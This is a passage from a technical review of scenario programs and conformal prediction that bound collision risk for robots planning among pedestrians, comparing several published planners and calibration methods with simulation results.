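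All of this assumes that every program along the way has a solution. They consider this reasonable for buildings. Where it isn't, they suggest soft constraints, which penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

### Why an average suits buildings and not collisions

A building controller saves energy by keeping rooms near the edge of the comfort range, where weather and occupants sometimes push them outside it. An hour that is slightly too cold does little harm and does not stop the next hour from being comfortable. Occupants care mainly about the total number of uncomfortable hours, and 5% of the hours in a year is 438 hours. Wind turbines are similar, because the fatigue life of their blades depends on how often high stress occurs.

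Limiting the share of steps spent in collision is unsuitable when a single collision ends the mission. Over a 20-step mission, a 5% time average permits one expected violation. It also permits large differences between steps. With 19 scenarios and two support scenarios, as in the example above, about 8% of steps have a violation probability above 20%. In a building, those steps are harmless if the others compensate for them, but a robot's safer steps do not protect a pedestrian it meets during a riskier one.

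A designer could still get a mission-wide bound from the theorem. By Boole's inequality, an ε of 0.25% is strict enough for the twenty-step mission, and the robot that follows a pedestrian would then need 399 fresh scenarios at each step. The bound would apply to the closed loop, and none of the collision-avoidance planners below provides such a guarantee.

The assumptions behind the guarantee are hard to meet with pedestrians. A pedestrian's successive moves are not independent, so the scenarios would have to be drawn from the distribution of the remaining walk given the walk so far. A set of recordings will rarely contain 399 walks that began in the same way, let alone a new 399 for each step. Planners therefore usually sample from a predictor's model, and their guarantees then hold under the model's distribution, which may differ from that of real pedestrians. The assumption that a solution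 always exists is also least plausible here, because the program tends to become infeasible when a pedestrian is about to collide with the robot.

### A risk bound at each step of the plan

*Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (De Groot, Brito and colleagues, 2021) applies scenario programs to a wheeled robot among pedestrians. The planner has a 3-second horizon divided into 15 steps and bounds the collision probability at each step separately.

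Every sampled pedestrian position rules out a disc, so the remaining space is not convex. The planner therefore replaces each disc with a straight line. The line is perpendicular to the direction from the robot's previously planned position for that moment to the sampled pedestrian, and lies one collision radius short of the pedestrian. The robot has to stay on its own side of every line, which makes the permitted region a convex polygon. Only scenarios that form an edge of this polygon can be support scenarios, and in the reported tests there were never more than 20. A drawback is that the previous plan largely determines on which side the robot passes a pedestrian.

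The planner needs about 53,050 scenarios for each step when the risk per step is 1.1%, β = 10⁻⁶, 50 scenarios are discarded and the support is at most 20. Samples from the middle of the forecast distribution almost never form an edge, so for Gaussian forecasts the designer can delete about 95% of them in advance.

De Groot and colleagues compared the planner with a predictive controller that avoids a fixed ellipse around each forecast and with CADRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran 100 simulated crossings for each number of pedestrians. With six pedestrians, the results were:

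| Planner | Highest collision probability at the first step | Times the risk limit was exceeded | Mean travel time | Mean (maximum) computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADRL | 86% | 43 | 8.7 s | 5 (30) ms |
| Ellipses | 12% | 13 | 8.3 s | 2 (20) ms |
| Scenarios | 0.03% | 0 | 7.4 s | 18 (66) ms |

The scenario planner had no collisions in these runs and arrived fastest, which the paper attributes to smoother trajectories. The slowest computation exceeded the 50 ms control period, but considering only nearby pedestrians reduced the maximum to 41 ms. The highest risk was about one-thirtieth of the limit, so the planner was still very cautious at the step that matters most. The guarantee for the whole plan is weak because a risk of 1.1% at each of fifteen steps can add up to 17%.

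The implementation also departs from the theory, so the stated guarantee does not cover the version that was simulated. To save time and keep the constraints from changing abruptly, it uses one batch of standard Gaussian samples for each pedestrian, and shifts and scales that batch to fit every forecast, at all steps of the plan and at all later times. The proof assumes independent samples for each step of the plan, and after the first move the robot's state depends on the batch. Reusing the batch probably made little difference in the simulations, because the measured risk was far below the limit.

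Feasibility did matter in a variant with forecasts truncated in width, where the first-step risk once reached 2%. The horizon had been too short to include the danger, so the robot had driven into a state from which no permitted plan existed. The planner also steered a real robot around two crossing pedestrians, but this was an illustration without collision or timing statistics.

### Safe Horizon MPC

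*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) bounds the risk of the whole plan. Its method, Safe Horizon MPC, treats the future paths of all nearby pedestrians over 20 steps, or 4 seconds, as one scenario. The 5% limit then covers a collision with any pedestrian at any time in the plan, so the designer no longer has to divide it among steps and pedestrians.

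Straight lines again replace the discs, but the robot's dynamics are nonlinear, so the program is not convex and the planner has to count the support scenarios after solving. Counting them by removing scenarios one at a time would require more than a thousand extra optimisations within 50 ms.

Safe Horizon MPC counts the scenarios that can affect the plan while the solver runs. The solver uses sequential quadratic programming, a standard method for nonlinear problems that solves a series of convex approximations. In a convex program, a scenario can affect the solution only if its constraint is active, meaning that the solution lies exactly on the constraint's boundary. The planner therefore counts every scenario that was active in any approximation, since the others could not have changed the final plan. Some of the counted scenarios may have mattered only in an early approximation, which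 makes the bound looser but still valid. In a small test with 250 programs, this count was higher than the one-at-a-time count in eight cases and lower in one. With 1,000 scenarios, it took about 13% as long as the one-at-a-time count.

The planner must still set N before it solves. De Groot and colleagues choose a support limit from experience, high enough that plans rarely exceed it, and compute N from the 2018 bound for non-convex programs. If a plan exceeds the limit and no earlier round produced an acceptable plan, the robot slows down. With a limit of 9, a risk of 5% and β = 0.01, the planner draws 1,237 scenarios.

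The planner also discards scenarios, partly to improve the plan and partly because a Gaussian forecast sometimes produces a sample in which a pedestrian overlaps the robot, which leaves no feasible plan. Every discarded scenario counts towards the support. In these simulations the planner discarded one scenario to improve each plan, and that scenario is included in the support limit of 9.

The updated version by de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based motion planning with bounded probability of collision*, no longer discards scenarios. A single slack variable relaxes all collision constraints by the same distance, so the relaxed program always has a solution. The 5% bound holds only when the slack is zero. Otherwise the robot has no certified plan, so it slows down or brakes. This version uses 1,351 scenarios and a support limit of 10.

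### What the simulations found

De Groot and colleagues simulated a robot among eight pedestrians, 100 times for each planner. In one setting, the pedestrians walk at a constant average velocity with Gaussian noise. In the other, each also has a 2.5% chance at each step of turning to cross. The deterministic planner avoids only the mean forecasts. The Gaussian planner, by Zhu and Alonso-Mora, limits the risk for each step and pedestrian separately. "Riskiest plan" is the highest collision probability of any plan, estimated afterwards with 100,000 samples.

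| Planner and risk limit | Riskiest plan, steady / crossing | Mean travel time, steady / crossing | Mean computing time, steady / crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no limit | 99.9% / 100% | 10.1 / 11.7 s | 13 / 204 ms |
| Gaussian, 5% per step and pedestrian | 22.6% / 31.8% | 10.3 / 16.6 s | 10 / 100 ms |
| Gaussian, 0.03% per step and pedestrian | 0.19% / 0.28% | 18.4 / 18.8 s | 11 / 106 ms |
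| 2021 scenario planner, 0.25% per step | 0.02% / 0.02% | 19.2 / 19.6 s | 83 / 73 ms |
| Safe Horizon MPC, 5% per plan | 0.92% / 1.07% | 16.0 / 16.3 s | 27 / 27 ms |

Only the planners in the last three rows guarantee a risk below 5% for the whole plan. Among these, Safe Horizon MPC was about 13% faster than the next best in both settings. Its computing time hardly changed with the shape of the forecast, whereas the Gaussian planner had to handle 21 separate possibilities for each pedestrian who might cross. The longest computation took 67 ms, more than the control period.

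The deterministic planner collided 102 times in the steady setting and 25 times in the crossing one. In the steady setting, the Gaussian planner with the loose limit made plans with a risk of up to 22.6% but never collided. Replanning had removed most of the danger before the robot reached it. The Gaussian planner also finished almost six seconds sooner than Safe Horizon MPC, whose certificate added time in that setting without preventing any collisions that the Gaussian planner would have had.

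Safe Horizon MPC is also more cautious than it needs to be, since even its riskiest plan had only about a fifth of the permitted risk. De Groot and colleagues point to a Monte Carlo planner by Brudermüller and co-workers that uses more of the permitted risk but takes about ten times as long to compute. By the formula for N, reducing the risk limit from 5% to 0.5% with the same support limit raises the number of scenarios from 1,351 to about 19,600, and De Groot and colleagues warn that computation may become excessive at that level.

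The 2023 simulations are less favourable. With four pedestrians, Safe Horizon MPC took 5.6 seconds, against 5.3 for a Gaussian planner limited to a 0.25% risk per pedestrian at each step. With eight pedestrians who might cross, Safe Horizon MPC collided three times, although none of its plans had a risk above 1.3%. The strictest Gaussian planner had no collisions and was only about half a second slower. De Groot and colleagues trace such collisions to pedestrians who began to cross towards the robot. The forecast changed between two control steps, the program became infeasible, and the robot froze in the pedestrian's path. These collisions are consistent with the theorem, which covers each plan at the moment the robot makes it but does not cover steps where the robot has no plan.

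The slack variable in the 2025 version gives the robot an action to take at such a step, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In the crossing simulations, the planner had to use the slack 50 times and exceeded its support limit six times.

De Groot and colleagues also tested the 2025 version on a real robot with up to three pedestrians in a space of 7 by 9 metres, using motion capture to track everyone's position. The robot had no collisions. It exceeded its support limit, set to 6 here, 30 times with three pedestrians and never with one, and it slowed down each time. These tests show that the method can run on a real robot in real time, but they are too few to check a 5% risk and include no comparison of travel times with other planners. In a driving simulator, the method took 88 ms on average and up to 135 ms, which is longer than the control period of 100 ms.

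### Certifying many programs in a row

A 16-second run at 20 plans per second contains 320 plans. With β = 0.01, the theorem allows about three of them to exceed the 5% limit. The probability that at least one does so is at most 320β, which is above 1 and therefore not a useful bound. Lowering β to 10⁻⁶ reduces this bound to 0.03%, so all 320 plans almost certainly meet the limit, as long as each uses fresh scenarios. The number of scenarios rises only from 1,351 to about 1,560, so there is little reason to keep β at 0.01. The risk of the driven trajectory remains unbounded, because 320 plans with a risk of up to 5% each could still add up to a certain collision.

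The fixed support limit is a larger source of waste. In the steady simulations, only 2 of 33,564 plans reached the limit of 10, so nearly every plan used more scenarios than its own support required. Berger and Jungers' repetitive scenario design, which learns N from the measured risk of past solutions, could in principle reduce this waste. They fit a distribution to past results, which lets them predict the risk for values of N they have never tried. They reject the rule of raising N after a solution that is too risky and lowering it after a safe one, because it would exceed the tolerance too often.

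The convergence proof assumes that the complexity is constant and that the problem does not change between steps. Under these assumptions, N eventually stays within one of the smallest sufficient value. A moving robot's problem changes constantly, so the evidence for this convergence in predictive control is experimental.

In all their tests, Berger and Jungers aim for a risk of at most 10% in at least 90% of steps. For the single safety margin, the smallest sufficient N is 22, and the method converged quickly. It also met the target on a path-planning problem in which the obstacles' distribution drifted over 100 steps, after they gave recent results more weight. On one problem with 400 variables, the method did not settle on a value of N and missed the 90% target. They attribute this to a complexity that varies widely from run to run. The method could fail in the same way for a robot that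 moves between empty and crowded pavements.

A target of 90% is also low for collision avoidance, since it lets one in ten plans exceed the tolerance. In two of the tests, measuring the risk of past solutions to within 2.5 percentage points took 10,000 extra samples per step. That accuracy is coarse for a robot with a 5% limit, and the sample count is over seven times the number of scenarios that Safe Horizon MPC draws for a plan. Berger and Jungers expect the trade-off to be worthwhile where samples are easy to obtain and the optimisation is slow, as it can be for non-convex programs whose solution time grows exponentially with N.

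## Where the scenarios come from

The scenario theorem bounds the violation probability under the distribution that produced the scenarios. The bound therefore applies to the deployed robot if it will face that same distribution. When the scenarios come from a simulator or a learned model, the bound is of little use for real pedestrians unless the model resembles them closely. The calculation is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from a stated 5% whether it refers to real conditions or to a model.

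A safety guarantee for the real system is easiest to get when only the noise is unknown. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues assume known equations of motion and independent samples of the disturbance in *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (2023). They compute a barrier function B, a non-negative function of the state that is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If B starts at γ or lower and rises by at most c per step on average, the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (γ + cT).

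B can be found from samples by replacing the condition on its average rise with a chance constraint and an extra margin of εM/(1 − ε), where M ≥ 1 is an upper limit on B. The resulting certificate covers the whole mission, but c cannot be smaller than the margin because B cannot fall below its minimum. A 5% risk over 20 steps therefore needs an ε of about 0.25%, the same as under Boole's inequality.

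### Recorded walks and recorded errors

Designers have no equations of motion for pedestrians, but they do have recordings, which can serve as scenarios. If the recordings are independent and come from the right population, they support a guarantee about how real pedestrians behave. However, they are drawn from all past situations, so the guarantee may not hold for the particular situation the robot is in.

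Suppose one pedestrian in ten glances at the road, half of those who glance then step into the robot's path, and nobody else does. A plan fixed in advance fails in 5% of missions, so a 5% certificate is correct. Once the robot has seen a glance, the probability of failure is 50%. The designer could use only recordings that begin with a glance, but collecting 643 of those takes about 6,430 recordings in total. Each further condition that one recording in ten meets multiplies the total by another ten.

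Recorded forecast errors make better use of the data. The designer runs the predictor on each recorded walk, subtracts the forecast from the pedestrian's actual positions, and stores the sequence of twenty errors. Adding each stored sequence to the current forecast gives N scenarios that start from the current pedestrian's position and preserve the way errors persist from one step to the next. If the errors do not depend on the situation, these scenarios are valid draws of this pedestrian's future.

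If the errors do depend on the situation, the failure rate can exceed the certified one even on average over all missions. For example, on a pavement with a kerb on one side and shops on the other, half the pedestrians might walk near the kerb and stray only towards the shops, while the other half walk near the shops and stray only towards the kerb. The robot passes each pedestrian on the side with more room, which is the side they stray towards. The stored errors mix both groups, so only half of them point towards the robot. If 5% of the stored errors exceed the robot's margin in that direction, 10% of the pedestrians it meets will stray beyond that margin.

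Both kinds of recording also leave out any reaction to the robot, unless it was already there when the recordings were made.

### Errors on the training data

The designer must measure the errors on walks that the predictor has not trained on. A predictor that memorises its training walks has no error on them. If the designer used 643 training walks as scenarios, the program would set a margin of zero, and the formula would still return a 5% bound.

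Ordinary regression has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a designer fits 200 coefficients to 400 observations by least squares. On average, the squared error is half the noise variance on those observations and 1.5 times the noise variance on new observations with the same inputs. If the noise is Gaussian and all observations have equal influence on the fit, a margin that covers 95% of the training errors covers only 74% of the new ones.

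The scenario theorem assumes that the new walk is interchangeable with the N recorded ones. This assumption fails if the predictor was trained on the recorded walks, because it was fitted to them and not to the new one. Adding more training walks as scenarios does not fix this, so the designer has to keep some walks out of training and use those as the scenarios. If the designer also uses them to choose between predictors, they become training data too.

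### Samples from a learned predictor

A generative predictor samples possible futures for the pedestrian in view. The planner can draw as many samples as it needs, all specific to the present situation. Safe Horizon MPC gets its scenarios from such a forecast distribution. De Groot and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that when a prediction model supplies the distribution, the guarantees "relate to the estimate" of it.

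Total variation distance shows how much of the guarantee survives. Let P̂ be the predictor's distribution, P the real one, and A the set of walks that would collide with the plan x\* that the robot has chosen. The probabilities of A under P and P̂ differ by at most TV(P, P̂), whatever the plan is. With confidence 1 − β, the scenario theorem gives P̂(A) ≤ ε, and therefore

V(x\*) = P(A) ≤ P̂(A) + TV(P, P̂) ≤ ε + TV(P, P̂).

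Suppose the distance is 0.1. For the convex task with ten speeds and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit rule of 2009 gives these figures:

| Risk certified against the predictor | Scenarios needed | Bound on the real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 953 | 15% |
| 1% | 4,764 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 47,632 | 10.1% |

At ε = 0.01, the predictor's inaccuracy accounts for ten of the bound's eleven percentage points, so using ten times as many scenarios lowers the bound by less than one point.

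The real risk may be far below the bound, since a predictor can be wrong about behaviour that doesn't endanger the robot. But optimisation tends to raise the risk, because it selects paths that look safe under P̂. Suppose one pedestrian in ten turns round and the predictor never forecasts this. The space just behind a pedestrian then looks free, so the shortest path may well run through it. If it does, nearly every pedestrian who turns round will collide with the robot.

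Recordings cannot give an upper bound on the total variation distance without further assumptions about the distributions, but they can be used to test the planner directly. A planner that passes the earlier test on 270 fresh walks meets the 5% limit with the same confidence as before, even if its predictor is poor. The certificate again applies to the real world, but it also again averages over all past situations.

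### Samples from a Bayesian posterior

Scenarios drawn from a predictor with one fixed set of parameters don't account for errors in those parameters. A Bayesian designer instead updates a prior distribution over models with the data and draws each scenario from a different model in the resulting posterior. *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems whose sensors do not measure the full state. Each scenario combines model parameters, a current state consistent with the measurements, and future noise.

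The parameters and states are sampled with particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, which constructs each sample from the one before. Only every fiftieth sample is kept, to make the samples nearly independent. No theorem establishes how long the sampler must run before its output follows the posterior.

The certificate holds for the true system only if the model family contains that system and the system is a random draw from the prior. Even then, the stated probability is an average over all the systems that fit the data. A 5% risk may mean that each of these systems fails 5% of the time, or that one in twenty always fails and the others never do.

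In the main simulation, a noisy sensor measures one of the system's two states, and the controller plans with 200 scenarios after 2,000 measurements. The solver found a plan in 81 of 100 runs. The certified bound on the risk averaged 11.0% at 99% confidence, and four of the 81 plans (4.9%) broke the constraint. Computing the bound took over four hours per run on one processor core because it required searching for a small set of scenarios that reproduces the plan. A second simulation used generic basis functions instead of the correct form of the equations. Only two of 77 plans failed, but the guarantee no longer applied because the generic functions cannot represent the dynamics exactly.

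In *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) avoid this search. They compute a plan from 400 posterior scenarios and count its failures on 5,000 fresh ones, which the sampler can produce without new measurements. If the plan fails too often, they put more weight on robustness and try again with another fresh set. They allow at most eight attempts and divide β among them.

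The test case is a simulated vertical farm that has to produce 8 kg of tomatoes per square metre by day 100, with at least 95% probability. On day 75, the planner sets the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the remaining days. It certified a plan in 155 of 200 runs, and all 155 reached the target. A planner that used only the average parameters missed the target in 119 of 191 runs, and one that used the prior without the measurements could not certify any plan. In the median run, the certified plan cost 24% more than a plan made with perfect knowledge, and replanning every five days reduced this to 14%.

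These simulations satisfy the conditions on the prior because every simulated crop's true parameters are drawn from it. Lefringhausen and colleagues built the prior from published values for two tomato and five legume varieties, and a real tomato variety may not behave like a draw from it.

### Scenarios from input–output data

Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) uses no explicit model. It stores a long record of inputs and outputs and forecasts with a weighted sum of recorded segments, chosen to match the recent past. If the system is linear and noise-free and the recorded inputs were varied enough, such sums reproduce every possible trajectory exactly. Otherwise the forecasts contain errors.

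Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, build scenarios from forecast errors. They run the DeePC controller on the system and store the difference between each measured output and its one-step forecast. The data from this run are separate from the data used to make the forecasts. In operation, each scenario adds a randomly chosen stored error to every step of the current forecast, and the plan must keep the output within its limits in all scenarios.

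Their theorem certifies the plan against the collection of stored errors, and random draws from that collection are independent whatever it contains. They store only errors far enough apart in time to be independent, to make the collection more representative, but a finite collection still misses rare errors. Suppose it holds 400 errors and the plan leaves room for the largest of them at each of 20 steps. Each of the 420 old and new errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that one of the 20 new errors will exceed every stored one is 20/420, or 4.8%. Under the certificate, this risk would be zero. The real risk is probably higher than 4.8%, because forecasts usually get worse further ahead and the stored errors are all one-step errors. Zieglmeier and colleagues use one-step errors because the controller replans at every step and never carries out a longer plan.

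In their first test, on a linear model of a Boeing 747, the forecast uses 961 weights. Counting each weight as a decision variable, they calculate that ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶ require 19,497 scenarios, but they use 50. A result by Schildbach and colleagues on constraints that involve only some of the variables reduces the requirement to about 1,080, because the output limits depend on the weights only through 40 predicted values (two outputs at each of 20 steps). Fifty is still too few, because a plan that stays as close to a limit as the scenarios allow at every step would have a roughly 30% chance of crossing it, even if all future errors came from the stored collection.

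The method nevertheless greatly reduced violations in the simulations:

| Test near the output limits | Violations, DeePC → with scenarios | Tracking error of first output, DeePC → with scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747, constant noise | 82 → 0 | 0.74 → 1.08 |
| Boeing 747, changing noise and wind | 97 → 11 | 2.27 → 2.46 |
| Two water tanks, nonlinear | 397 → 40 | 2.71 → 0.66 |

Tracking improved for the water tanks because the controller used the stored errors to correct a systematic offset in the forecasts. In the last two tests, the controller kept replacing old errors with new ones. This let it adapt, but the errors no longer came from one fixed distribution, so the theorem does not apply.

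### Robust scenario programs

Erdoğan and Iyengar proposed a remedy in 2006 for scenarios sampled from a slightly wrong distribution. The plan must be safe for every walk within distance r of each scenario, not only for the scenario itself. They assume the true distribution lies within r of the one sampled from, in the Prohorov metric. By the Strassen–Dudley theorem, real and sampled walks can then be paired so that each real walk is within r of its sampled partner, except in a fraction r of pairs.

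If a real walk collides with the plan, either it is more than r away from its partner, or its partner is within r of a colliding walk. The first case has probability at most r, and the scenario theorem bounds the probability of the second by ε, so the true violation probability is at most ε + r.

The number r is both a distance and a probability. With distances in metres, r = 0.03 adds 3 cm to the clearance and three percentage points to the bound on risk. This works well for small position errors. If a very precise predictor places everyone 3 cm too far to the left, the Prohorov distance is at most 0.03, while the total variation distance can be close to 1, which makes the earlier bound useless. Missing behaviour is harder to cover. If the predictor leaves out the one pedestrian in ten who turns round, r is about 0.1, so the robot keeps an extra 10 cm from everyone and the bound on its risk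 still rises by ten percentage points.

The robust program can also be hard to solve. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) calls it intractable because each sampled constraint stands for infinitely many others, and notes that the required sample size grows with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the constraints. Neither difficulty affects the robot that follows a pedestrian. Its robust constraint only widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.5 + r metres, and the program remains convex, so 643 scenarios are still enough.

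The designer also has to know r. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) studies plans that satisfy the chance constraint for every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance θ of the recorded data. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If that average is at most 1 cm, at most 5% of real walks lie more than 20 cm from the recorded walks they are matched with. With 20 cm of extra clearance, the difference between the distributions therefore adds at most five percentage points of risk.

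With more recordings, we can use a smaller θ, but for whole walks θ can shrink extremely slowly. A walk of twenty steps has forty coordinates, so in the worst case halving the distance between the recordings and the true distribution takes about 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) times as many recordings.

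## Conformal calibration of trajectory predictors

A conformal region around a forecast does not depend on the robot's plan, so the number of recordings needed to calibrate it does not depend on how many variables the planner optimises.

In its original form, conformal prediction retrains the predictor for every calibration point, which is impractical for neural networks. Papadopoulos and co-workers introduced a cheaper version in 2002, now usually called split conformal prediction, which trains the predictor only once:

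1. Train the predictor on one part of the recorded walks and hold out the other N walks as the calibration set.
2. Run the predictor on each held-out walk and compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the forecast missed. An example is the distance in metres between the forecast and the true position at step 10.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score of rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the conformal threshold C, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
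5. For a new walk, the prediction region contains every position whose score would be at most C. In the example it is a disc of radius C around the forecast for step 10.

With 100 calibration walks and ε = 0.05, the threshold C is the 96th smallest score. If k is larger than N, there is no kth smallest score, so C is infinite and the region covers the whole pavement.

### Why the rank is enough

Let S be the score of the new walk, and suppose that no two scores are equal. The N + 1 scores are exchangeable, so S is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1 among them. This is the only line of the proof that uses exchangeability. S exceeds C exactly when its rank is above k, and N + 1 − k of the ranks are. Therefore

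P( S > C ) = (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1) ≤ ε.

Coverage is thus at least 1 − ε, and rounding up adds less than 1/(N + 1) to it. Ties can only increase coverage.

The "+ 1" in the rank formula accounts for the new walk, and it matters when N is small. The ordinary 95th percentile of 20 scores is the 19th smallest, which gives coverage of 19/21 (90.5%). The formula gives rank 20 instead. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that choosing this rank amounts to solving a scenario program with one variable and N − k discarded scenarios.

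Each calibration score has to come from a separate, whole walk, because errors within the same walk can be dependent. Suppose a designer records one pedestrian for twenty steps and treats the twenty errors as separate scores, which meets the formula's minimum of 19 for a 5% bound. If each pedestrian's error stays constant throughout the walk, the threshold equals this one pedestrian's error, and on average half of all other pedestrians have larger errors.

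Some methods calibrate on a single trajectory by adjusting the threshold as new errors come in, an approach called adaptive conformal inference. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) notes that this approach guarantees coverage only asymptotically and not for all steps of a trajectory at once. A robot on a twenty-step mission needs a guarantee for all twenty steps together.

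### Separate thresholds or one score

Lindemann and colleagues calibrate each step separately and use Boole's inequality to divide ε equally among the steps. With ε = 0.05 and T = 20, each step gets 0.0025, so a finite threshold requires at least 399 walks. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest error at that step. With 2,000, it is still only the fifth-largest error.

Using one score for the whole walk avoids dividing ε. Let eₜ be the forecast error at step t, and let

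S = max( α₁e₁, …, α_T e_T )

with positive weights αₜ. If S is at most C, every error eₜ is at most C/αₜ, so a single threshold gives a disc for each step and all the discs hold together with probability at least 1 − ε. Only 19 walks are needed for ε = 0.05. With 2,000 walks, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest score, which is much less sensitive to a few outliers.

The difference grows with the number of pedestrians. *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes the maximum over pedestrians as well as steps, so 19 recordings of the whole group are still enough. A separate threshold for each of five pedestrians at each of twenty steps would require 1,999 recordings.

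### Choosing the weights

With equal weights, every step gets the same radius. Forecasts get worse further ahead, so the last steps would determine this radius and the region for the first step would be far too large. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) choose the weights that minimise the 95% quantile of the scores on a separate set of walks, subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to one. Without the last condition, the best choice would be all zeros.

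The program is hard to solve because its objective contains both a maximum and a quantile. Encoding the maximum exactly requires a binary variable for every walk and step. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the optimal value stays the same if each walk's score is only required to be at least αₜeₜ for every t. The quantile is the solution of a small linear program, so they replace it with that program's optimality conditions. These are linear except that, in some pairs of non-negative quantities, at least one must be zero, which makes the result a linear complementarity program. With 50 walks, this program took 0.2 seconds to solve on average, compared with 0.5 seconds for the exact encoding.

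In one run with simulated pedestrians, the weight fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the twentieth, so the last disc had about 18 times the radius of the first. The objective favours small early discs. Because the weights sum to one, minimising C is the same as minimising the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. A designer who cares more about later steps can use another objective, and the coverage guarantee still holds.

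The weights need separate data because fitting them to the calibration walks tends to make those walks' scores smaller than a new walk's score. Suppose a designer uses the same 19 walks for fitting and calibration. The threshold is then the largest score, and the best weights make each disc just large enough for the largest error recorded at that step. If errors at different steps are independent, a new walk leaves at least one of the twenty discs with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, instead of 5%.

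In a second test, on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, Cleaveland and colleagues split 1,000 trajectories between setting the weights and calibrating the regions. Using 400 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller but raised the standard deviation of coverage from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues avoid the extra data set by setting each weight to one divided by the largest error at that step on the training data. Training errors are usually smaller than errors on new data, but they only set the relative sizes of the discs, and the calibration walks set the threshold. Yu and colleagues report that this takes less computation than optimising the weights and gives similar regions.

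Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, use one linear program to fit both the shape and size of the region on the same data. This rules out the rank argument, so they use the scenario theorem, whose bound accounts for the number of fitted parameters. Their regions are zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric polytopes. Unlike boxes, zonotopes can represent errors that tend to occur together.

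### How much smaller the regions are

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the weighted score with separate thresholds in 100 random splits of the data, with a target of 95%.

| Test | Steps | Coverage with separate thresholds | Coverage with one weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians | 20 | 99.45% | 95.58% |
| Simulated fighter jet | 25 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

With separate thresholds, only 0.55% of pedestrians left their regions, about a ninth of the rate the target allows. The paper describes the regions from the weighted score as significantly smaller, but plots the average sizes without stating a ratio. The data set was also small for the older method. With at most 646 calibration walks, its rank formula picks the largest error at every step.

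The gain depends on the errors. If they are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and a walk that is badly forecast at one step is equally badly forecast at all the others, separate thresholds give discs with exactly twice the area. If errors at different steps are independent, the areas are almost the same. Heavy tails increase the gain. If errors persist across steps as in the first case, but the probability of an error larger than r falls as 1/r², separate thresholds give discs with twenty times the area. Cleaveland and colleagues likewise attribute the larger improvement for pedestrians to the longer tails of the pedestrian forecast errors.

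### One calibration set for a whole fleet

The rank argument gives a marginal guarantee, but all the robots in a fleet usually get their threshold from the same calibration set. The coverage from that set follows the Beta distribution described earlier. If the walks are independent and no scores are tied, the N scores' percentiles in the true score distribution are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these percentiles, so it follows Beta(k, N + 1 − k). Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, traces this result to work on tolerance regions in the 1940s.

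For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the rank is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%, and 48% give less than the nominal 90%.

A fleet with a threshold at the lower end of that range has about 1,190 misses in 10,000 missions instead of 1,000. Giving each robot its own calibration set would largely average out such differences but would require 1,000 new recordings per robot.

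Long, Zhao and colleagues measured this effect on image classification in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026). They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on the other 49,000, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, therefore use a data-conditional guarantee for motion planning. They take a low quantile of the Beta distribution as the guaranteed coverage. For the threshold above, the firm can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 88.4%. To guarantee 90% instead, it has to choose a higher rank. Vovk gives the exact condition, which is that at least k of N independent trials succeed with probability at most β when each succeeds with probability 1 − ε. For N = 1,000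 and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Guarantee | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Calibration sets with coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 901 | 90.0% | 48% |
| Data-conditional, β = 0.1 | 913 | 91.2% | 9% |
| Data-conditional, β = 10⁻⁶ | 943 | 94.2% | fewer than one in a million |

Long and colleagues tested the exact condition with β = 0.1, and 90.4% of calibration sets reached the target. The average prediction contained 2.0 labels, compared with 1.8 for the marginal threshold. Vovk gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which raises the required level by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). This formula was more cautious than necessary: every calibration set reached the target, and the average prediction contained 2.7 labels.

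The simpler formula also needs much more data. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the exact condition needs at least 59 walks to give a finite threshold, and the simpler formula needs 639. For ε = 0.001, the minimums rise to 2,995 and about 1.5 million. At β = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05, the exact condition needs at least 270 walks, the same number needed when a finished plan is tested on fresh recordings and never fails.

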